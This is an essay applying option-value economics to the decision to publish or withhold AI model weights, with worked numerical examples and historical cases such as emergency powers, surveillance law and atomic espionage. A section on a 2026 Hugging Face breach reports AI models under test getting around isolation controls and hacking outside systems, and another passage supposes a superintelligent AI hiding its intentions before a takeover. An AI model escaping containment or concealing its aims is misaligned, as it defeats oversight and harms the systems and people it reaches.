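Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) presents a version of their example in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will either rise or fall next period. Building now lets the firm earn money sooner, but it can't recover the cost of the factory if the price falls. The chance to invest therefore resembles a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

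The same method applies to a model release. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that publishing a model would bring society a net benefit of 60 if its dangerous skills prove manageable, and a net loss of 100 if they don't. The chance of the good case is 0.7. Publishing now is therefore worth

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12.

Since 12 is more than zero, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend publication. But suppose the developer can wait one period and will know by the end of it which case holds. It then publishes the model only in the good case. People get the benefit later, so it counts for 0.9 of what it would be worth today, and waiting is worth

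0.9 × 0.7 × 60 = 37.8.

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as publishing now, even though publishing now looks worthwhile. Publishing immediately would be the better choice only if the delay eliminated over 70% of the benefit.

### Two measures of option value

The environmental and financial theories of option value measure different things, as Mensink and Requate showed in 2005, contrary to Fisher's argument that they measure the same thing. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. Quasi-option value, the environmental measure, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to postpone. The Dixit-Pindyck option value, the financial measure, is how much better off someone is being able to postpone and learn than having to choose now or never. Traeger also defines a "simple option value", the gain from being able to act later without learning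 anything in the meantime.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value of publishing now | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 12 |
| Simple option value | 0.9 × 12 | 10.8 |
| Quasi-option value | 37.8 − 10.8 | 27 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 37.8 − 12 | 25.8 |

Under Traeger's rule, a developer adds the simple option value to the quasi-option value and publishes now only if doing so is worth more than that total. Here publishing now is worth 12 and the total is 37.8, so the developer should wait.

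The quasi-option value of 27 equals the discounted loss the developer expects to avoid by not publishing a dangerous model (0.9 × 0.3 × 100). It would be the same if the good case were worth 600 instead of 60. Without learning, waiting would be worth 10.8, less than publishing now.

The Dixit-Pindyck value of 25.8 is the most that society should give up to be able to wait. That maximum therefore limits how much risk of entrenched control people should accept for a delay.

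### When waiting can also become permanent

Suppose there is a chance *q* that control over the model becomes entrenched during the waiting period. Its holders then never release it, and their control costs society 100. Waiting is now worth

37.8(1 − *q*) − 100*q*,

or 37.8 − 137.8*q*. Each additional percentage point of risk costs about 1.4 units. Waiting remains better until 137.8*q* reaches 25.8, which happens when *q* is about 0.19. At a *q* of 0.25, waiting is worth only 3.35, so publishing now is clearly better.

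The open-later argument assumes that *q* is zero. In this example, it still gives the right answer if *q* is 5% or 10%, but it fails well before entrenchment becomes more likely than not. Since publishing a model can also lead to entrenched control, *q* should include only the risk that waiting adds.

The break-even value of *q* depends heavily on how long entrenched control would last. At a discount rate of 0.02, a permanent harm of 2 units a year adds up to 100 units. If the recovery rate were 2% a year, the total would fall to 50 and the break-even value would rise to about 29%, even if nobody ever released the model. If entrenchment did 1,000 units of harm, publishing now would be better once *q* passed 2.5%. Two people could therefore agree that a delay carries a 10% risk of entrenchment and still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects the regime to fall and the other doesn't.

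### What environmental economists found

Economists who study pollution have dealt with irreversible losses on both sides for decades. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) points out that one kind of loss is a reason to wait and the other a reason to act early. A policy against pollution has sunk costs, such as the money power stations spend on filters, which favour waiting until people know whether the policy is necessary. But some environmental damage is permanent, so acting early brings a "sunk benefit" that people can't obtain by acting later. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects. Pindyck reports Charles Kolstad's finding that faster learning favours lower emissions today if the policy has no sunk cost, but that the effect of uncertainty is ambiguous once part of the cost is sunk.

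Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion now to end 300,000 tons of yearly emissions, or decide in ten years. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will be $10 or $30, with equal probability, and the policy will be worth adopting only if it is $30. Acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion by the usual calculation. But waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds only $1.243 billion in pollution damage, so it is slightly better.

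Small changes to the assumptions reverse this result.

| Version of the example | Policy cost saved by waiting | Damage added by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollution fades half as fast | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

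The third version matters most for AI. When the government can undo most of the policy, it has less to lose by acting early. Similarly, a temporary ban on publishing a model is much easier to justify if a court or legislature can end it in practice.

The last version illustrates what Pindyck calls a "good news principle". Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive here only because the low estimate is lower, so the government would have more reason to regret the policy if the news were good. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the irreversible step is the release, so the value of waiting comes from the chance of bad news about it.

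Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, include both irreversibilities in a model with no final date. Nobody can remove pollution simply by choosing negative emissions, but society can pay once to reduce the accumulated stock to the level it wants. If this clean-up is cheap, society should pollute more than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities, because it has an affordable remedy. If the clean-up is expensive, society should pollute less. The two effects cancel at a cost of about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Pommeret and Prieur's preferred estimate is $27.28, at which the irreversibility of pollution prevails. (Their conclusion names the irreversibility of the policy as the stronger one, but their numerical results show the reverse, and less pollution is what the irreversibility of pollution implies.)

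After a model is released, the closest equivalent to a clean-up is building a defence. Pommeret and Prieur's result suggests releasing models more readily when such defences are cheap, as software patches often are, and holding back when they are slow and expensive, as vaccines are.

Other research finds that the irreversibility of the policy often matters more. Sims and Finnoff state this as the usual result in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (2016) and re-examine it for cases where crossing a tipping point causes permanent damage. Their earlier conference paper, *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (2014), describes decisions guided by an environmental threshold and an economic one. Sims lists "political inflexibility" alongside sunk costs as a source of economic irreversibility. Using the example of Asian carp invading Lake Michigan, he suggests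 that such disputes may persist partly because people disagree about how reversible the damage is.

These papers disagree about which irreversibility is stronger because the answer depends on costs, rates of decay and what people can repair. We also can't use their numbers to work out which is stronger in AI. A country that buys unnecessary filters loses money but keeps its courts and elections, so it can choose better next time. Entrenched control could take away that ability. The closest parallel may be a model by Narain and Fisher, described by Pindyck, in which a catastrophe can strike at random and reduce everyone's welfare to zero for ever. This risk affects decisions much as a higher discount rate would. In the release example, a 10% risk of entrenchment shrinks the later benefit in the same way, from 37.8 to about 34, but living under the entrenched regime subtracts another 10.

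### Speed limits for a technology that can't go backwards

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, applies these ideas to AI. It models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may prove harmful, while society learns about the harm over time. In the model, society should adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it would lose more if the technology proved harmful. Firms that don't bear all of the damage won't choose the best pace by themselves. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps, but usually isn't enough.

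A developer can follow this advice with a closed model, for instance by serving software companies first and power stations only later. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer keep the model out of any sector.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that regulators first decide whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a restricted setting, then use what they learn to release or withdraw it. This would work well for a closed service, but an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is published, so regulators would have to discover any reason to stop its release beforehand.

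In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. Learning by doing means expanding its use and seeing what happens, which is risky if people can't reverse the expansion. Learning by waiting means letting time alone bring new evidence, which delays the benefits. Some side effects might appear only after both wide use and enough time. In their model, a firm chooses at each date how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can never reduce that level. The technology is either good or bad. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it may capture an outsized share of the gains or escape part of the harm.

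In the release example, if the developer bore only half of the loss in the bad case, publishing now would be worth 27 to it instead of 12. If it bore none of the loss, publishing now would be worth 42, more than the 37.8 it could get by waiting, so it would publish immediately even though society would be much better off if it waited.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the firm may go by each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself. Their first theorem is that no system of caps or taxes guarantees society a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it wants to take. If the firm knew nothing extra, the regulator could do no better than make the choice herself. If the firm does know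 more and stays below the cap, its caution can only help, because a firm that likes risk more than society does wouldn't hold back without good reason.

Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if she never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. If she threatens a tax that she would later prefer to drop, a firm that foresees this might change its behaviour to influence what she does next. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee.

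They add that their results still hold if waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safer, for example by developing vaccines. The results therefore apply to much of the argument for delaying a dangerous release while governments build defences.

The model assumes, however, that only the technology is irreversible. Waiting delays benefits but does no other harm, and the regulator can always raise the cap. In the release example, this means that *q* is zero. The model also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, so she raises the cap when the evidence is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. Whether the theorems can guide policy in a country where the regulator itself might become entrenched depends on the answers. A ruler who benefits from a low cap could leave it in place for ever, and his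 policy would still be consistent over time.

### What has to be true for waiting to pay

The OECD chapter states plainly that waiting gains nothing if people can't learn anything useful in the meantime. Tests will rarely identify every dangerous model, so suppose they catch only some and never raise a false alarm. The table gives the highest risk of entrenchment at which waiting is still better than publishing now.

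| Chance that the model is dangerous | Tests catch every dangerous model | Tests catch half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 37% | 23.4% |

Waiting justifies a larger risk of entrenchment when the tests are better or the model is more dangerous. If the model is probably safe, even a small risk of entrenchment is too much, because waiting prevents little harm. In the bottom row, publishing now has an expected loss of 20, so it is the better choice only if waiting has a larger expected loss.

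A developer can learn some things by waiting, such as whether further training brings out a dangerous skill. It can learn others only by seeing people use the model, and a closed service provides some of that evidence. But a closed service won't show what thousands of strangers would do with the weights. If only a release could provide that evidence, postponing the release wouldn't produce it.

It's also easy to exaggerate the importance of option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same could be true of AI models. If experts can't agree whether a dangerous release would do 100 or 10,000 units of harm, that disagreement will probably affect the decision more than any refinement of the theory.

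The option to release also has to remain available until the evidence arrives. Suppose the risk of entrenchment is 5% in each period. Waiting is then worth about 31 if the decisive evidence arrives after one period, 21 after two, 13 after three, and about 6 after four, which is less than the value of publishing now. A delay can therefore be justified at the start and become a mistake if its supporters keep extending it. The option also loses its value if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model or thieves leak the weights.

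Finally, the holder of the model must be willing to release it for other people's benefit. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats a company's product releases as options that it uses to increase its own value. A company may keep a safe model closed if it earns more from exclusive access than it would from an open-weight model. A government that uses the model to watch its opponents has a stronger reason to keep it closed. Even with perfect tests and no risk of entrenchment, waiting is better in the example only if there is at least a 32% chance that the holder will release the model once it proves safe. With a 10% risk of entrenchment, that chance has to be at least 65%.

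Several moderate problems can together remove nearly all the advantage of waiting. Suppose the tests catch three-quarters of dangerous models, the holder has an 80% chance of releasing a model that passes, and the risk of entrenchment is 10%. Waiting is then worth about 12.4, barely more than publishing now.

People who support a delay should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect, when it will arrive and who could force a release if the evidence supports one. "We can always open it later" is a reasonable argument from a company that faces competitors and independent courts, but a much weaker one from a government that controls the tests, the courts and the only copy of the model.

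### Rules that don't use probabilities

Nobody can measure *q* precisely, but some decision rules don't need it. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, publishing now and waiting both have a worst outcome of −100, so maximin doesn't favor either. If the loss from entrenchment were 101 instead of 100, maximin would favor publishing now, even if entrenchment had a one-in-a-million chance and the model was very likely to be dangerous.

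The precautionary principle has a similar problem, because a strict version would forbid both publishing and an open-ended restriction. In practice, people usually apply it only to the option that seems new or active. An AI developer might treat publication as the risky step and secrecy as the safe default, while an opponent of licensing might treat the licence as the risky step, and both would reach the conclusion they started with.

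Minimax regret does better in one respect. It picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. The example has four possible cases, depending on whether the model is safe and whether waiting would lead to entrenchment.

| Case | Publish now | Wait | Regret from publishing | Regret from waiting |
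|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model, no entrenchment | 60 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| Dangerous model, no entrenchment | −100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Safe model, entrenchment | 60 | −100 | 0 | 160 |
| Dangerous model, entrenchment | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 100 from publishing and 160 from waiting, so publishing now is the better choice under the rule. This breaks the tie because regret, unlike maximin, includes the benefits people lose by waiting for tests on a model that was safe all along. If control becomes entrenched in the meantime, they suffer the entrenchment as well. If the harm from a dangerous release were greater than 160, waiting would be the better choice.

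But minimax regret still doesn't account for how likely each case is, so it leads to publishing in this example even if entrenchment is almost impossible. The result can also depend on which options people include. The rule tends to select a compromise that is never far from the best choice, which is a reason to look for measures between full release and an open-ended monopoly. If nobody has looked for such measures, minimax regret is a poor justification for publishing a dangerous model.

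If each regret is weighted by its probability, publishing and waiting have equal expected regret at a *q* of about 0.19, the same break-even point as before. Decision-makers can use that point without knowing *q* exactly. If they agree that a particular delay carries a risk of between 1% and 10%, waiting is worth between 24 and 36 units, at least twice as much as publishing now, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change their choice. If they can only say that the risk is between 5% and 40%, the decision depends on where in that range the risk lies. They should then find out how easily the courts, a new government or rival developers could end the delay.

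## How each mistake can bring about the other

A developer that publishes a model to prevent a monopoly could help create one. If criminals used the model to spread a deadly virus, a frightened public might let the government take charge of every capable model, and the government might keep that control after the outbreak. Conversely, a government that keeps a dangerous model to itself gives rivals a reason to steal it, copy it or publish their own, so the capability may spread before anyone has built defences.

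### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the first danger in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. In a war or depression, people demand action and the government takes on new spending and new powers. Afterwards it gives up many of them but keeps some, so it starts the next crisis with more than it had before the last one. In *Government Growth*, Higgs calls this a "ratchet effect" and describes two ways it works. Some powers stay in statutes and court rulings, as with New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Public opinion also changes, and many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had come to favour it after fifteen years of depression and war.

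Higgs's own figures for government spending, as a percentage of economic output, partly support him.

| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |

Britain's share doubled across the First World War and stayed high, while neutral Sweden's barely moved, but by 1996 Sweden's was by far the largest of the three. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, makes this objection and adds that Sweden's depression in the 1930s was fairly mild. So a crisis can raise spending abruptly without being the main reason for its level decades later. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied 69 countries between 1975 and 2015 and found some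 evidence that policies adopted in economic crises tend to stay, whichever party governs next. They think governments can reverse such policies, but found no clear sign that they do on average.

Spending is a poor guide to AI, though, because exclusive use of the best models might add little to a government's size but a great deal to its power to coerce people, a distinction Higgs makes. Unlike rent control, a monopoly on AI for surveillance and policing would also help people stay in office, so those who gained it in an emergency would have both a reason to keep it and better means of doing so. The surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy for a vulnerable world has the same drawback.

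About nine in ten national constitutions let the government take extra powers in an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. These increases are relative, so if the risk of erosion were 4% a year in normal times, 75% more would make it 7%. Part of the link may exist because governments that are already weakening democracy have more reason to declare emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause of harm.

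A government with a good legal record before a disaster will not necessarily act lawfully during one. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that during the pandemic unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. One possible explanation is that countries with demanding rules have more rules to break.

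An emergency can also formally end while its main effect remains. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. During the emergency, voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency. The emergency ended in 2018, but the stronger presidency remained. An observer who measured only the emergency's length would have recorded a recovery after two years.

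### American surveillance law since 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Mercatus Center's *Is 9-11 a Crisis to be followed by a Leviathan?* applied Higgs's theory to the new security measures. The evidence from the quarter of a century since then is mixed.

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The National Security Agency later relied on Section 215 of the act to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection the next month. The agency abandoned the more limited replacement in 2019, and Section 215 lapsed in 2020. Ending bulk collection took about two years once the public knew of it, but the programme had already run in secret for much longer than that. A secret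 use of AI could likewise be almost impossible to undo until somebody discloses it.

The surveillance power in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been harder to remove. Congress passed the section in 2008, and it lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), argues that a temporary counterterrorism power has spread to drug cases and cybersecurity.

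Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and by law each approval stays valid for its full term even if Congress lets the power lapse. The current approval lasts until March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over data in the meantime risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports.

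Congress withheld its consent, which doesn't fit a simple ratchet, but its reasons were partly accidental. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 because Democrats objected to the acting director of national intelligence. It also reports that a court opinion criticized how analysts searched Americans' messages, and that the administration still had not published the opinion weeks after a legal deadline. Legislators were therefore debating renewal without the best evidence about how officials had used the power.

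An emergency law that confined capable AI to licensed holders could leave them with a monopoly after it expired. If each licence ran for a year, the monopoly would last up to a year longer than the law. The holders would also control much of the evidence about whether the monopoly was still necessary.

### Would early harms bring controls in time?

Scott Alexander argued against openness in 2015, but he no longer wants to fight it and describes himself as neutral. He explained why in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. In 2015 he had assumed that anyone with the right algorithm could become a leading AI developer. He now finds openness less frightening because people can use an open-weight model but can't easily build a better one.

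He argues that people resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, but that the political reaction is strong, perhaps too strong, once a small one has happened. He concludes that safety advocates should use their limited influence to seek early restrictions only where waiting for the first harm would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think it is true of hacking, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would act long before the internet became unusable.

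Alexander points out that most recorded bioterrorist attacks outside government programmes have killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban open models.

Alexander considers the strongest objection to be that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold improvement and the thousandfold one. Suppose attempts occur once every two years on average and the interval lasts one year. The chance of no attempt is then e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the first warning would more likely than not be the catastrophe. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If they became four times as frequent,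 the chance of no warning would fall to e^(−2), or about 14%. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm people enough.

His reply weakens the objection but leaves a serious risk, because nobody knows either number. A second problem is that a ban after the first deaths would stop new releases but leave the published models in circulation, and people keep finding ways to make old models more capable. So the ban would have to come while even the improved versions of those models were still fairly harmless.

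Alexander's argument also relies on the reaction that Higgs warned about. A frightened government that bans everything after two deaths may well prevent a pandemic, but it may also gain control over AI when few people are willing to oppose it. Anyone who counts on early harms to produce restrictions should also consider the harm done by restrictions that never end.

### Ted Hall and the reward for breaking a monopoly

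Ted Hall joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944, when he was 18, and began passing information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union later that year. Decades later he said he had feared what the United States might do with a nuclear monopoly, especially if a depression followed the war. This was only part of his motive, as he also had left-wing sympathies. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist on the project, gave the Soviets more detailed information. The Soviets tested a close copy of the American design in August 1949, and historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two.

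The spies shortened a monopoly that was likely to end soon anyway, but they also gave the bomb to Stalin, whom his own people could not remove. Theft tends to help those who can run spies, and they may be worse than the original holder. Still, secrecy created part of the motive for the theft, since Hall would have had no monopoly to break if the Allies had shared the research. Secrecy also affected allies. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, and within months the British government decided to build its own.

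Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, and Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against supposed communists in government the following month. Centralisation had led to a leak, and exposure of the leak strengthened the case for more control at home, through loyalty investigations and secrecy. That cycle did not become permanent, because the Senate censured McCarthy in 1954.

Commey offers a simple model of how restriction affects people who badly want a model. Each may get a good enough substitute by several routes, such as theft, copying a hosted model's answers, or waiting for a rival's release. If the routes are independent, their yearly rates add. Suppose the rates are 0.05 for theft, 0.2 for copying and 0.5 for a rival's release. The total is 0.75, and the average wait is 16 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait by only about a month.

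The rates also depend on effort, and Commey shows that effort rises with the value of access. Suppose an actor's rate is 0.1 per year without effort, and effort adds 0.2. Under Commey's formula, with his discount rate of 35%, doubling the value of access raises the added rate to about 0.3, which shortens the expected wait from 3.3 years to 2.5. The increase is modest because each further unit of effort costs more than the last. These figures are invented, and Commey says nobody has measured the real rates.

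The type of restriction also affects how a model might spread. A company that sells access to its model exposes the model's answers to copying. A government can prevent this by restricting the model to its own agencies, but doing so makes the weights more valuable to a foreign spy or an employee who distrusts the government.

### Why Chinese laboratories publish their models

A competitor can also end a monopoly legally by publishing a comparable model. DeepSeek did so in January 2025 with R1, under a licence that allows almost any use. Commey argues that this shortened any advantage an American laboratory could have gained by withholding a similar model.

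American restrictions are not among the documented motives for such releases. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection against competitors. He thought publishing attracted talented staff and earned respect. He complained that American chip controls hindered DeepSeek's work but did not give them as a reason for publishing.

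Chinese laboratories may also publish models to undercut American companies' prices or to win customers who fear that Washington will cut them off, but these motives are inferred. Commey notes that companies can gain from open release by driving down the price of a rival's product or by setting a technical standard, but this doesn't show what a particular Chinese laboratory intended. He also presents R1 and Kimi K3 as examples of a Chinese policy of building open-source communities abroad. The action plan he cites dates from July 2025, which is too late to explain R1, though it may have encouraged later releases.

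The timing is also inconclusive. Moonshot announced K3 about a month after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, but it must have started preparing a model of that size much earlier. DeepSeek had been publishing weights since 2023, before it was a serious rival to the American leaders. American restrictions probably did not cause Chinese laboratories to start publishing weights, though they may have made doing so more profitable. The motive matters to someone deciding whether to withhold a model mainly because it affects what those laboratories would do next. If they publish to recruit staff, they will go on publishing even if American companies become more open.

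### After the Hugging Face intrusion

Alexander lists the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face among the events that made people react after long neglect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model the company had never released. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented these break-ins.

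OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and later announced that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, but outside review is a weaker check when the company under review chooses the dates it covers. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which excluded the earlier weeks when warning signs had appeared.

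After having to switch to an open-weight model during its investigation, Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders hold a vetted model of their own in reserve. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack.

The American government did not restrict open-weight models in response. The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes on software flaws found with AI, a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so it wasn't a reaction to it. In August, officials still planned to exempt open models from voluntary review, and in late November, even after Black October, the White House again declared its support for them.

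This is weak evidence against both Alexander's expectation that early harms will quickly bring controls on open models and the fear that any AI scare will lead to a government monopoly. The evidence is weak because the intrusion came from a closed laboratory and a deadly attack would probably provoke a much stronger response.

### The example with both links

In the numerical example, publishing now was worth 12, and waiting was worth 3.35 if it carried a 25% risk of entrenchment. The calculation left out the chance that a harmful release leads to entrenched control and the chance that a withheld model leaks.

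Suppose first that a harmful release leads to entrenchment half the time, through emergency powers that outlast the disaster. The model is dangerous with a chance of 0.3, and entrenchment costs 100, so publishing now loses a further

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15.

Its value falls from 12 to −3. Waiting is still worth 3.35, because the developer publishes only a model that tests have shown to be safe. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance that a harmful release causes entrenchment exceeds about 29%.

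Now suppose that a withheld model also has a 0.2 chance of leaking before anyone has learned whether it is safe. Assume that thieves get it but the public doesn't, so the leak brings no benefit and does not weaken the holder. If the model is dangerous, the leak costs 100 directly and another 50 on average through entrenchment. This happens during the waiting period, so it counts for 0.9 of its present value. Waiting therefore loses

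0.2 × 0.3 × 150 × 0.9 = 8.1,

which reduces it from 3.35 to −4.75. Publishing now is better again, at −3. The ranking changes back when the chance of a leak exceeds about 16%. (This sum counts some entrenchment twice, where both waiting and the leak would have caused it. Counting it once gives about −4.1, which is still worse than −3.)

The result also depends on who gets the leaked model. If everyone got it, and this removed the entrenchment risk that waiting creates, the leak would have the same effect as a late release, worth 0.9 × −3, or −2.7. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 3.35 + 0.2 × −2.7, or about 2.1.

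| Assumptions | Publish now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links between the mistakes | 12 | 3.35 | Publish |
| Harmful release causes entrenchment half the time | −3 | 3.35 | Wait |
| Withheld model may also leak to thieves | −3 | −4.75 | Publish |
| Withheld model may instead leak to everyone | −3 | 2.1 | Wait |

The model is equally dangerous and the tests are equally good in all four rows. Someone who wants to publish the model to disperse power therefore has to estimate the chance that a disaster would concentrate power again, while someone who wants to withhold it has to estimate how long they could keep it secure, and from whom. Neither can justify their choice just by showing that the other side's mistake would be terrible, because their own choice may lead to that mistake.

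In the third row, both options are worth less than zero, where zero is the value of a model that nobody releases or uses to entrench themselves. A developer that foresaw this before training would do better not to train the model, unless somebody else was about to train a similar one.

Firmer limits on emergency powers would improve both options in that row. If they cut the chance that a harmful release or leak led to entrenchment from 50% to 25%, the value of publishing now would rise from −3 to 4.5, and the value of waiting from −4.75 to −3.4. Better security would improve only the value of waiting. Cutting the chance of a leak from 20% to 5%, while keeping the chance of entrenchment at 50%, would raise that value to about 1.3 and make waiting the better choice.

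## Open release as a binding commitment against monopoly

The numerical example assumed that publishing a model removes the risk that its holder becomes entrenched, unless the model causes a disaster. The reason is that neither the developer nor a later government can recall the weights, which is also why release is frightening. A company that promises to keep its service open to everyone can break that promise under a new owner or on a minister's orders. Someone who fears monopoly more than misuse may therefore want the release to be irreversible.

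### Why a seller might give up control

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up a choice can be an advantage. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit, because the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. But if the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

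Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, applied this idea to a monopolist with a new product. Customers must spend money before they can use the product, for instance on training staff, and the monopolist can then raise the price. Customers who foresee this may not buy. The monopolist can therefore earn more by ensuring in advance that it will face competition later, for example by licensing a second supplier.

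Suppose, in an invented example, that a program is worth 100 to a customer and costs 40 to install. At a price of 50, the customer would gain 10. But after installation the seller can charge almost 100, and the customer would lose nearly 40. A customer who expects this won't install the program, and the seller earns nothing. If the seller licenses a rival and competition holds the price at 50, the customer installs it. Even if the rival takes half the sales, the seller earns an average of 25 per customer. Farrell and Gallini find that committing to competition in this way pays when setup costs are large. When they are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without it.

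*Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (2023) describes the same problem with a gas pipeline. The supplier has an incentive to promise low prices until the pipeline is finished and to charge as much as it profitably can afterwards. A buyer that could also import liquefied gas would never do so while both sources cost the same, but its ability to switch would limit what the pipeline's owner could charge. Similarly, an open-weight model can help customers who never run it, because their supplier knows they could switch to it.

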